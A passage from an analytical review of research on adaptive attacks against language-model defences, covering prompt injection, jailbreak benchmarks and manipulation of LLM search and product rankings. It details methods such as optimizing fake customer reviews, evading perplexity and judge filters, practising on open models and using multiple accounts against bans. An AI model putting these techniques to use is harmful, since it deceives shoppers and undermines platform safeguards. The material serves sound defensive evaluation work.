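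If every hidden instruction in a filter's training data addresses the assistant by name, the filter may learn to detect the name. It would then catch other instructions that use the name but miss one that leaves it out. Holding out some of the collected attacks for testing would not reveal this, because those attacks address the assistant by name too.

Researchers met this problem years earlier when they tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually create these images by following the gradient, which shows how to change the pixels to increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless,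 so the standard attacks failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers substituted approximations for the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the other two defences, which trained the classifier on attacks freshly optimized against it, still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack, and its original claims stood.

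By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks in some way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless circumvented all 13 defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, which made it a fixed attack for the purposes of their test. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their result does not mean that every such defence would fail. It does show that readers can't judge how thorough a test was from a paper's description of it as adaptive.

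### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) similarly re-evaluated 12 defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some added warnings or reminders to the model's prompt, some trained the model to resist attacks, some used a separate detector, and some relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

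For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families. Gradient attacks used the model's internal calculations. Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model to improve with experience. Automated search had a language model revise its earlier attempts based on their results. Human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The researchers set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

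Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads emails, files and other material that may contain injections. Automated search reached 96% on a subset of the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded less often, 71% of the time, when the detector PIGuard protected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but PIGuard also lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

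Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, so the two kinds of test can be compared on the same systems:

| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | none | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PromptGuard | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% |

Besides underestimating the attacker, a test with a fixed attack can hide differences between defences. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even when the model had no added defence, so any filter placed in front of it would have scored perfectly, including one that did nothing. Under automated search, the detector PromptGuard made no difference to the attack's success rate, while PIGuard lowered it by about a third.

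The search could query each system up to 800 times. When it succeeded, the median number of queries it needed ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. These medians exclude the scenarios in which it never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect.

On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, while the search was a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In one contest against the defence MELON, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, a rate that would suggest excellent protection if the number of people trying were ignored.

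Tests of MELON also give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. In one test, the attack search reached a 76% success rate without being told about this check and 95% once it had the details, so most of its success came from ordinary trial and error.

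Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences. When they attacked detectors, they gave the search access to the detector's confidence score, which a real system might keep private. The success rates above 90% also do not hold for every model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence, although the researchers believe a larger budget would have raised those rates.

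Later work also suggests that some defences do better. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) presents RETA, a defence that trains a model on many successful rewordings of attacks. The most effective of six adaptive attacks without access to model weights succeeded 7.5% of the time on one small model and 5.0% on another. Successful attacks on the first model needed a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign. However, RETA's developers ran these tests themselves, and Tramèr and colleagues showed how often defences with such results fail when outsiders try to break them.

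An adaptive search can also miss attacks that a fixed list contains. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for automated attacks on AI agents, the search sometimes did worse than a blunt, well-known injection, mostly against weak defences that the injection already defeated. The search started from known attacks but could not return one unchanged. A real attacker could use either the known attack or the search's result, whichever worked better on each target, as in Goodfellow's bundling.

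### Do these results apply to search rankings?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns jailbreaks and injected commands. A web publisher who wants a better ranking usually gets slower and less reliable feedback than the attackers in these studies. Participants in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, and try again immediately. A publisher has to edit a page, wait for the search engine to fetch it again, and then ask questions whose answers vary between runs.

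This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose an AI search engine cites a blender page in 10% of relevant answers, and a new version would raise the figure to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the publisher would need about 680 answers for each version. Testing 50 versions would take about 34,000 answers, and competing pages or the engine itself might change in the meantime. For bundling, Goodfellow assumes that the attacker can try many attacks and see which works. He notes several conditions that make this harder, including random outputs, limited time and the risk of a ban for suspicious behaviour.

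A publisher can avoid much of this delay by practising on another model. Nimase and colleagues optimized product descriptions by querying Llama-3.1-8B and then gave the same texts to other rankers. The gains were about as large on two other open models, but roughly half as large on GPT-4o-mini. A seller on a shopping platform may not need a substitute model if edits appear within minutes.

Someone manipulating rankings also has an advantage over someone attempting prompt injection. An AI agent should never obey a command hidden in an email, so its developers can train it to ignore all such commands. They have made progress, and Schneier reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 2.0% of cases. But a search engine is supposed to use a page's text to rank it. It cannot ignore claims that a blender is quiet or durable, because honest sellers make them too.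 A model that resists every hidden instruction may still rank a persuasive but misleading listing first.

Experiments on rankings suggest that feedback helps, though less dramatically than in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Nimase and colleagues had the same language model write promotional additions to product descriptions with and without feedback from the ranker. Without feedback, it wrote a single addition. With feedback, it proposed many versions and kept improving those that ranked best, using an average of 74 ranker outputs per product. In a list of ten products, the single addition raised a product by about half a place on average, and the version refined with feedback raised it by about 1.6 places. Refining with feedback moved 24% of products into first place, compared with 7% for the single addition.

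Nimase and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, but the guided search also had many more attempts, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The guided search was also not clearly better than every fixed method. A rewrite that combined several persuasive styles, without consulting the ranker, raised products by about 1.1 places. The guided search did not differ from it statistically significantly after correction for the study's many comparisons, and on GPT-4o-mini the two were about equal. For this task, a good list of fixed attacks may come fairly close to matching an adaptive attack.

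Nimase and colleagues tested adaptation only against the ranker. None of their attacks could learn from the language-model judge they used to detect manipulation, and they warn that their detection rates may therefore be optimistic. A seller who knew which versions the judge flagged could keep searching among the ones it missed.

*E-GEO* did include an attacker that tried to avoid detection. It first tested 14 fixed manipulative rewriting instructions on 200 pairs of queries and listings, and found that open manipulation hurt listings under the engine's clause against questionable content. It then had an optimizer revise such instructions so that listings would rank well without being flagged under the clause. The optimizer drifted towards non-manipulative prose, and the paper concludes that the remaining gains come from better content. That conclusion depends on how reliably the flags identify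 misleading claims, especially those that look like normal sales copy, because an optimizer rewarded for avoiding flags will produce unflagged text whether or not it is honest.

### When a fixed test overstates the threat

The inequality at the start of this section holds only if the attacker can carry out every attack on the test list. If some attacks require access the attacker lacks, the static average may be higher than anything the attacker could achieve in practice.

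Nimase and colleagues retested StealthRank, a method that uses a model's gradients to write text that promotes a product. They took texts that StealthRank's own software had produced and scored, and scored them again with a shared prompt and ten random product orders. The ranking gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05 of the maximum, and on one dataset from 0.43 to 0.03. The researchers kept the texts and ranking model the same but changed the prompt format, query wording and handling of product order all at once, so they could not say which change mattered most. A seller who does not know the platform's prompt would probably get a gain closer to that of the second test.

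In the same study, persuasive rewriting, which needs no access to the ranker, moved products more than gradient methods, which need the model's weights. This contradicts the usual assumption that more access makes an attacker stronger. The result applies to attackers who have the weights but not the prompt. Someone with both might do much better, but Nimase and colleagues did not test that case.

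Experiments that hand a manipulated page directly to the language model can also overstate the threat, because they skip retrieval, where almost all the old spam failed in the study by Chen and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within a defence's stated threat model to count as breaking it, and the attacks used in a test must meet the same requirement.

Both errors can occur in one benchmark. If half its attacks are gradient strings that assume knowledge of the prompt, and the other half are persuasive rewrites by someone who never saw the filter, the first half will look too dangerous and the second half too weak. The average might be about right but still lead the platform to choose the wrong defence. A perplexity filter would improve the score considerably because it catches gradient strings, but it would do nothing about the persuasive texts in the study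 by Nimase and colleagues, which were on average more predictable to a language model than the original descriptions.

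## How does a manipulator adapt to a defence?

A manipulator adapts by trial and error. The blender seller edits the listing, asks the shopping assistant for a blender, sees where the product ranks, and keeps the edit if it helped. The next edit builds on the best version so far. A seller can do this by hand or with a program in which one language model proposes edits and another ranks the results.

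A seller who tries different versions of a text and drops those that rank badly can adapt to a defence without knowing it exists, because the dropped versions will include those that a filter demotes. Knowing the defence's rules helps, but the attack on MELON by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in most cases without that knowledge.

### What feedback does a publisher get?

Live answers are the most faithful feedback because they reflect every stage of the engine, from retrieval to any filter. But they vary from run to run, so a publisher may need hundreds of them to tell whether a new version of a page is better than the old one. Visibility trackers automate this by asking several engines a fixed list of questions at regular intervals and counting how often each brand appears. An engine can restrict this tracking by capping queries or blocking automated ones.

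A manipulator can test versions of a page on an open model instead of the live search engine. They download the model, give it the page along with rival pages, and get a ranking in seconds, as often as needed. The engine's operator never sees the failed attempts. But the open model may rank text differently, and it lacks the engine's index and filters. A sensible manipulator would therefore do most of the testing on the open model and try only the few best versions on the live engine.

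Indexing delay slows testing on a live search engine. If the engine's crawler returns to a page every two weeks, a publisher can test about 26 versions of it in a year. A publisher with 100 pages can test 100 versions at once, but then has to separate the effect of the wording from the differences between the pages.

Penalties can matter more than delay. Suppose that each version of a listing has a 3% chance of succeeding and a 6% chance of getting the seller banned, and that otherwise the seller tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is then

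0.03 / (0.03 + 0.06) = 1/3

and no number of attempts can raise it. Doubling the risk of a ban helps the platform as much as halving the seller's success rate, since either change brings the chance down to 20%. But a ban also hurts any honest seller whom the platform flags by mistake, and it deters only people who cannot easily start again. With three separate accounts, the manipulator's chance goes back up to 70%. The promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced had 1,985 accounts.

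### Tree search with ranking feedback

An early automated version of this loop came from Pfrommer and colleagues, who presented it at the EMNLP conference in 2024. They first turned the seller's aim into a number. If there are n products, the one that the answer mentions first scores n, the next scores n − 1, and so on, while a product that the answer leaves out scores 0. The attacker then looks for the text a, placed at the start of the product's page, that gives the highest average score:

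maximize E[score(a)] over all a in A

The average covers random orderings of the pages and random variation in the model's answers. With eight products, a text that puts the target first in half the answers and last in the rest averages 4.5, so a single lucky answer has little effect on the average. A is the set of texts the attacker may use, for example those below a certain length or perplexity.

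Pfrommer and colleagues adapted a jailbreaking method, known as a tree of attacks, to search for effective prompt injections. An attacking model writes several injections, tests them on the model that recommends products, and reviews the results before writing more. The researchers report that this reliably promoted low-ranked products. Injections developed on their simple test set-up also worked on Perplexity's online models, so an attacker could practise elsewhere before attacking a deployed engine. The researchers assumed that the engine would still retrieve the altered page, and had only preliminary evidence that the injections preserved the page's match with the query.

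### Optimizers that learn what an engine prefers

By 2026, optimizers were using the same kind of feedback to write text that looks like ordinary product copy. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, CORE, in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They took 200 products in each of 15 categories, collected the top ten Amazon results for each, and tried to promote the product in last place. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 ranked the lists. Without edits, the target never reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order they were given.

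In CORE, a model first writes an argument for the ranking the seller wants. The program adds this argument to the target's description and has the engine's model rank the ten products again. An optimizer compares the new ranking with the desired one and revises the argument until the rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out. The ranking is the only feedback. In another version, the argument is written as a review by a customer who claims to have bought the product and compared it with others. With the better of these strategies, the last-ranked product moved into first place in 80.3% of trials and into the top five in 91.4%.

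CORE can also optimize a string of symbols on an open model that stands in for the target model. Jin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and showed it a few examples of the target model's rankings so that it would behave similarly. They compared all three kinds of text with older methods on home and kitchen products. The table gives the share of trials in which the target product reached first place.

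| Method | Model used to develop the text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search of Pfrommer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Strings of Kumar and Lakkaraju | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| CORE, strings | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| CORE, arguments | the model under test | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
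| CORE, reviews | the model under test | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

Fluent text did clearly better, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the writing and how much from better feedback. CORE's arguments and reviews were developed using rankings from the model they were meant to influence, while the other texts were developed on a small open model as a stand-in. The example rankings seem to have made little difference to the stand-in, since CORE's strings did about as well as those of Kumar and Lakkaraju.

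Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 4 respond more to arguments and the other two models more to reviews. The evidence for this is thin. With GPT-4o, arguments did better than reviews by only two percentage points in home and kitchen products, and reviews did better in beauty products, at 85% against 82%. A seller may not need to know precisely which approach works better on an engine. When a different company's model revised the arguments for GPT-4o, they still put the product first in 74% to 77% of trials.

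These success rates apply only to products already among the ten candidates, because the researchers gave the lists directly to the models. The optimizer also received all ten positions after each attempt, but a shopping assistant may name only three products, so a seller who moved from eighth to fifth would see no change.

Other optimizers make milder edits. *AgenticGEO* (2026) describes a self-evolving system whose instructions include making a source sound more authoritative, using more technical vocabulary and improving its flow. The instructions forbid new claims and require the model to preserve the content. A publisher who learned which of these styles an engine rewards could gain visibility without inventing a review or a statistic, and a fact-checker would find no new claims to dispute.

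### Tuning an attack or switching to another kind

A manipulator can respond to a defence by adjusting the current attack, for example by trying other symbols in a string, or by switching to a different kind of attack. A filter for unnatural text gives manipulators a reason to switch. Jin and colleagues measured the perplexity of their texts and asked 20 people to judge whether the texts had been manipulated. The perplexities below are averages for the GPT-4o experiments.

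| Text | Perplexity | Share that people judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Original listing | 31 | 12.0% |
| Optimized string | 1,527 | 98.5% |
| Argument | 72 | 62.1% |
| Review | 32 | 18.4% |

A filter that blocks everything above a perplexity of 100 would stop the typical string but let the typical argument through. A limit of 50 would stop the argument too, but not the review. Catching the review would require a limit so low that it also blocked many honest listings. Human reviewers would do little better, since they flagged reviews only slightly more often than unaltered text.

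Switching would cost this seller nothing, because the reviews also ranked better than the strings. More generally, if G(k) is the largest gain that an attack of kind k can make while still passing the filter, the manipulator can get

max over k of G(k)

A defence that reduces G for one kind of attack lowers this maximum only if that kind was the best available. In the home and kitchen test on GPT-4o, strings put the product first 33% of the time, arguments 81% and reviews 79%. A perplexity limit of 100 would remove the strings but not the arguments, which are the seller's best option. A limit of 50 would also remove the arguments, but the seller could switch to reviews, and the success rate would fall only from 81% to 79%.

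An optimizer that can only tune strings would not find this. It might use thousands of attempts to make the strings slightly more readable, and its failure would make the filter look strong.

### When the defence changes too

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternated turns of attack and defence. They studied search agents, language models that repeatedly search a collection of documents and read several before answering. The agents answered questions rather than ranking products. The attacker tried to make the agent either rely on a forged document or give up.

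The researchers used five models: Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo and Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Each model answered 100 test questions from each of three sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from different documents. The agents searched a fixed collection of 197 million web pages. For each question, a language model forged a document containing a wrong answer, and the software added it to the search results if it was relevant enough to rank in the top five.

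The paper describes the contest as an optimization problem with two levels. In round t, the defender has knowledge K(t) and the attacker has a pool of strategies P(t):

K(t) = the knowledge that gives the highest accuracy against P(t − 1)
P(t) = the pool with the highest success rate against an agent that has K(t)

Neither side can solve its problem exactly. The defender is given a written description of the attacker's known strategies and the types of question those strategies work on, and is warned to treat matching documents sceptically. The attacker revises its pool of strategies by trial and error, responding only to the current defence without planning for the defender's next move.

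Each strategy is a short description of how to mislead the agent. To create the first pool, the researchers made three attempts on each of 20 training questions and had a language model compare the failures with the successes. In every later round, the program tries each strategy on three questions. A language model reads records of what the agent did and writes a revised strategy, which the program scores on a fixed set of 20 questions. If the revision closely resembles an existing strategy, it replaces its predecessor only if it scores higher. A new kind of strategy joins the pool, replacing the weakest one if the pool already has ten.

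The program can therefore switch to a different kind of attack as well as refine an existing one. One early strategy planted several documents that agreed on a false claim and another that dismissed it as a misconception. A later version dropped the open contradiction, which had made the attack easier to spot. By the second round, the program had replaced this approach with a single document that answered the question correctly but contained small inconsistencies.

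The researchers measured each round under two conditions. In "Evo", the revised strategies face the defence from the previous round. In "Sync", the defender has also learned the revised strategies. There was no earlier defence in round 1, so "Round 1 Evo" means an agent with no warning. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA for two of the models, followed by averages, calculated from the published results, over all 15 combinations of model and question set. "Deceived" is the share of questions on which the agent relied on the forged document, and "refused" is the share on which it gave up because the forgery contradicted other documents.

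| Stage | Strategies the defender knows | GLM-5.1 accuracy | Qwen3-Max accuracy | Deceived, average | Refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 92% | 92% | – | – |
| Round 1 Evo | none | 30% | 20% | 26.7% | 47.9% |
| Round 1 Sync | round 1 | 82% | 22% | 17.3% | 44.5% |
| Round 2 Evo | round 1 | 78% | 16% | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| Round 2 Sync | round 2 | 80% | 23% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
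| Round 3 Evo | round 2 | 79% | 22% | 16.1% | 49.1% |
| Round 3 Sync | round 3 | 82% | 25% | 17.3% | 47.7% |

Before the agent had any defence, GLM-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 30%. A warning about the manipulator's strategies brought it back to 82%, and it stayed close to that for the remaining rounds. Accuracy recovered less on the other two question sets, from 9% to 57% and from 16% to 49%. On HotpotQA, the same warning raised Qwen3-Max's accuracy only from 20% to 22%.

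Most of these failures were refusals. In round 1, GLM-5.1 refused 57 of the 100 HotpotQA questions before the update and 13 after it. Qwen3-Max refused between 59 and 73 at every stage. The agents' instructions help explain this. They told the agent to refuse whenever documents clearly contradicted each other, and not to judge which was more credible. The added warning told it to be sceptical of suspicious documents and check them against others. The two models may differ in which instruction they follow when the instructions conflict, and not only in how easily a forgery fools them.

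Comparing each Sync result with the next Evo result shows what the attacker gained by adapting, since the defence is the same in both and only the strategies have changed. Wang and colleagues add the deceived and refused shares together, and this total rose by 2.4 percentage points after the first update and by 4.7 after the second. Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-Max, the researchers again paired each round's attacks with each round's defences. Where a pairing also appears in the main results, the two accuracy figures differ by up to four points.

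They found clearer evidence when they gave the defender the initial strategies and then left its knowledge unchanged for three rounds. Between rounds 1 and 3, accuracy fell by five to ten points for both models on all three question sets. On HotpotQA, for example, Qwen3-Max's accuracy fell from 25% to 20% and then 15%. Against agents with no defence, the later strategies were only two or three points more effective than those from round 1. This suggests that the attacker was learning to get around the defence, not just becoming more persuasive.

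However, much of the drop in accuracy came before this process began. The initial pool, without any revision, cut Qwen3-Max's accuracy on HotpotQA from 92% to 23%, and one round of evolution lowered it to 20%. For Qwen-Turbo, the initial pool cut accuracy from 90% to 38%, and evolution lowered it to 28%. The experiment does not compare attacks with and without feedback, because the initial pool also drew on feedback from comparing attempts on the training questions.

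Wang and colleagues found that the evolved attacks deceived the agent less often than AuthChain, an existing method that writes a document to suit each question but does not learn from the agent's responses. Before the defence was updated, AuthChain deceived the agent more often in all 15 combinations, averaging 51.1% against 26.7% for the round 1 strategies. After the update it still led, by 23.9% to 17.3%. The evolved attacks came out ahead overall only because they caused far more refusals.

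That result follows partly from the scoring, which gave a strategy as much credit for a refusal as for a deception. A blender seller would give less credit for a refusal, because an assistant that finds the reviews contradictory and recommends nothing has not helped the seller. A refusal might still please someone who wants to harm a rival. If the program rewarded only recommendations, it would probably keep different strategies.

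The attacker also had advantages that a publisher lacks. It had each question and its correct answer in advance, and it could read the agent's visible reasoning and searches. The software also attached the question to the forged document when calculating the document's relevance, which helped the document appear in the results. The 15 experiments took 345 hours and nearly 297,000 model calls, including the defending agents' calls. Each experiment averaged about 23 hours and 20,000 calls.

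The defender also had an unusual advantage because it received a description of the manipulator's methods, which real manipulators do not give to search engines. But it could use this description only as a warning in the agent's instructions. It could not retrain the model, check who had published a document, or ban anyone.

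## What do current benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Wang and colleagues let an attacker and a defence respond to each other over several rounds, but few other researchers have done this. Most evidence about ranking manipulation instead comes from benchmarks, which are shared collections of queries, pages and attacks that let researchers compare methods under the same conditions. To make this possible, designers hold parts of the search engine fixed, such as the prompt, the list of candidate pages, the competitors' texts, the ranking model or the filter. Real engines and manipulators can change all of these, so a benchmark may make manipulation look more or less dangerous than it is.

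Three benchmarks differ in what they hold fixed. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase and colleagues) compares attacks on short lists and tests two filters against those attacks. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) has several competitors rewrite their pages at once. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes the retrieval and reranking stages that the other two leave out.

| | GEO-Bench | C-SEO Bench | SAGEO Arena |
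|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 729 targets in 83 lists | about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents | 2,700 queries and 171,003 documents |
| Candidates | fixed lists of 7 to 10 | fixed lists of about 5 to 10 | retrieved again after each rewrite |
| Competitors | unchanged | between none and all of them rewrite | unchanged |
| Models that rank or answer | four language models and a cross-encoder | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | a reranker, then GPT-5-mini |
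| Filters | a language-model judge and a keyword list | none | none |

### How GEO-Bench scores an attack

Nimase and colleagues took their 729 targets from five existing datasets. Most are products, and a few are web pages, news articles or debate texts. Every item in a list serves once as the target while the others keep their original descriptions.

They tested 15 methods. Ten are rewriting styles, such as adding quotations or sounding authoritative. Three use a model's gradients to find a string to add to the listing. In the other two, a language model writes a short promotional addition. One of these makes a single unguided attempt, and the other uses the target's ranking to guide a search adapted from the tree search of Pfrommer and colleagues.

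The main ranker was the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then gave the same texts to Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, and to a cross-encoder, a smaller model that scores each listing against the query without seeing the rest of the list. Because the order of products in the input can affect a language model's ranking, each one ranked every list in ten shuffled orders, and the researchers took the target's median rank. A target missing from the model's answer counted as one place below last.

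The main measure is normalized rank gain:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (list length − 1)

If a blender moves from a median rank of 6.5 to 3 in a list of eight products, its score is (6.5 − 3)/7 = 0.5. A negative score means the edit pushed the product down the list.

An attack that always put its target first would average about 0.5, because the targets include items that already rank well. In a list of ten, the item ranked last could gain 1, the fifth about 0.44, and the first 0. The highest score on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.179, is therefore a little over a third of the highest possible average.

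The guided search achieved that score, compared with 0.053 for the single unguided attempt. The three gradient methods gained 0.013 to 0.031 under a prompt their optimizers had not seen. The search took about 300 GPU hours in total, while two of the gradient methods took 400 or more each, so more computing does not explain the search's lead.

The search tested each candidate text in only two product orders. When Nimase and colleagues tried ten new orders, 22% of the targets that the search appeared to have moved into first place were not first. A seller who stops after two lucky answers would likewise overestimate how well the text works.

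The choice of products affected the results as much as the choice of method. The guided search gained 0.32 on Ragroll, a set of 399 products, but 0.05 on STSData, a set of three small catalogues where no method did much better. The published averages give each dataset equal weight. If every target counted equally instead, the gradient method RAF would rise from 0.026 to 0.097 and overtake the single unguided attempt, because RAF worked well on Ragroll and lowered its targets on two other datasets.

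All the lists are short and in English, and the descriptions are brief. In one dataset, the researchers cut each description to at most 200 characters, or about 35 words, and the guided search could add up to 60 words. Sixty words would be a much smaller share of a full web page, so they might have less effect there.

### What a filter leaves behind

Nimase and colleagues ran two filters on the edited texts. The first is a language-model judge that gives the probability that a description contains manipulative content. They set its threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original descriptions. The second flags any text that contains one of 24 words or 54 phrases, including "best", "leading" and "top choice". The table shows the rank gain on Llama-3.1-8B before filtering and the gain that remained after each filter.

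| Method | Gain before filtering | Edits the judge flags | Left after the judge | Left after the keyword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search, Llama-3.1-8B writing | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Guided search, Qwen2.5-14B writing | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 |
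| Single unguided attempt | 0.053 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| StealthRank strings | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 |

The judge did poorly against Content Improvement, a rewrite that combines several persuasive styles, despite a seemingly high AUROC of 0.91. Researchers often use AUROC to summarize a detector's performance. It is the chance that the detector gives a manipulated text a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

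An invented example shows how such a detector can still miss most edits. A judge scores 100 honest blender listings and 100 edited ones:

- honest listings: 90 score 0.1 and 10 score 0.6
- edited listings: 30 score 0.8 and 70 score 0.4

The 30 most suspicious edits score higher than all 100 honest listings, and the other 70 score higher than 90 of them, so the AUROC is (30 × 100 + 70 × 90)/10,000 = 0.93. But a platform willing to flag at most 6% of honest listings must set its threshold above 0.6, and so catches only 30% of the edits.

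The judge flagged 31% of Content Improvement edits, most of which had not promoted their targets. The published averages imply that flagged edits had gained about 0.05 each and those that passed about 0.16. Removing the flagged edits therefore reduced the overall gain by only about a seventh, from 0.125 to 0.108.

This may have happened because one threshold covered all five datasets. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of originals overall, it flagged 17% of those in STSData and none in Ragroll. Content Improvement gained most on Ragroll, so the threshold was probably most lenient where manipulation worked best. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because they calculated it for each dataset separately and then averaged the results.

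A platform that adds a new product category could wrongly flag many unedited listings. When Nimase and colleagues chose a 5% threshold using the other four datasets and applied it to STSData, the judge flagged 13 of 30 unedited listings (43%).

Combining the filters helped. If a platform removed every edit that either filter flagged, and accepted flagging 10% of originals, no rewriting style would keep a gain above 0.046, but the guided search with Qwen2.5-14B writing would keep 0.081.

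None of these attacks was designed to get past the judge, a limitation Nimase and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the attacking model from Llama to Qwen cut the share of flagged texts from 60% to 22% and nearly doubled the residual gain, even though neither model received any information about the judge.

The keyword list would be easier to evade. It reduced Content Improvement's gain to 0.015, but a seller who knew the list could tell the rewriting program to discard any version containing a listed word. The gain might not fully recover, because some of the persuasive effect may come from those words, but the benchmark does not test this.

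*C-SEO Bench* and *SAGEO Arena* have no filters, so they may overstate how well edits would work on an engine that removes some of them.

### The prompt and the ranking model

Testing with a fixed prompt can exaggerate the effectiveness of an attack optimized for that prompt. In the retest of StealthRank's promotional strings, a different prompt and new product orders cut the average gain from 0.25 to 0.05. The gain fell from 0.43 to 0.16 on Ragroll and from 0.08 to −0.02 on the items from *C-SEO Bench*, where the strings slightly harmed the listings they were meant to promote.

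Because the benchmark uses its own prompt, its results may understate the threat from gradient methods. A seller with the model's weights could optimize a string for a platform's exact prompt if that prompt leaked or came from an open-source shopping assistant.

Two benchmarks can also give different results for the same rewriting method on the same ranking model. Puerto and colleagues found that Content Improvement raised products by 0.11 to 0.18 places on GPT-4o-mini. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase and colleagues found a gain of 0.082, which is about 0.7 places in a list of ten. The two tests used different products, prompts and tasks. Puerto and colleagues had the model recommend the best five products, while Nimase and colleagues had it rank them all, so a rise from ninth to seventh might show up only in *GEO-Bench*.

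In *GEO-Bench*, changing the language model affected the size of the gains more than the ranking of the methods. Rank correlations between models were 0.84 to 0.94, but Content Improvement gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B and only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. A platform using GPT-4o-mini would overestimate its risk if it relied on the Mistral result.

The cross-encoder agreed much less with the language models. Adding quotations produced a gain of 0.105 on Llama-3.1-8B but a loss of 0.103 on the cross-encoder. A rewrite called LLM Guidance, which puts a summary at the top of the listing, produced gains of 0.079 on Llama and 0.288 on the cross-encoder, perhaps because the summary repeats the product type and so matches the query better. Some engines use a cross-encoder to choose candidates and then a language model to write the answer. In those engines, a page with added quotations might be dropped before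 it reaches the language model, which would have ranked it higher.

The four language models are small, and newer ones might respond differently. Larger models are not necessarily harder to manipulate. The optimizer CORE, described in the previous section, put the last product first in 80.3% of trials on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3.

But that test was easier for the attacker. Martinez points out that CORE always started with the last product in a fixed list, so its target had about twice as much room to rise as the average target in *GEO-Bench*. The University of Illinois lab behind CORE says that a commercial GEO platform, TopCited.AI, grew out of this work, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

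### Competitors who rewrite too

*C-SEO Bench* covers product recommendations for retail goods, video games and books, and questions about news, debates and general web topics. Puerto and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one document and measured how much earlier the answering model cited it. When GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers, only three of the paper's 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement. These were Content Improvement for retail goods, and LLM Guidance for retail goods and video games. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers, no combination produced a significant improvement, and every rewriting method caused retail products to be cited later on average.

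Those averages combine gains and losses. LLM Guidance raised 26.2% of retail products, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were, for an average rise of 0.36 places. A seller who could measure the effect would keep a rewrite that raised a product and undo one that lowered it. If the changes were more than random variation between answers, that seller would do better than the average.

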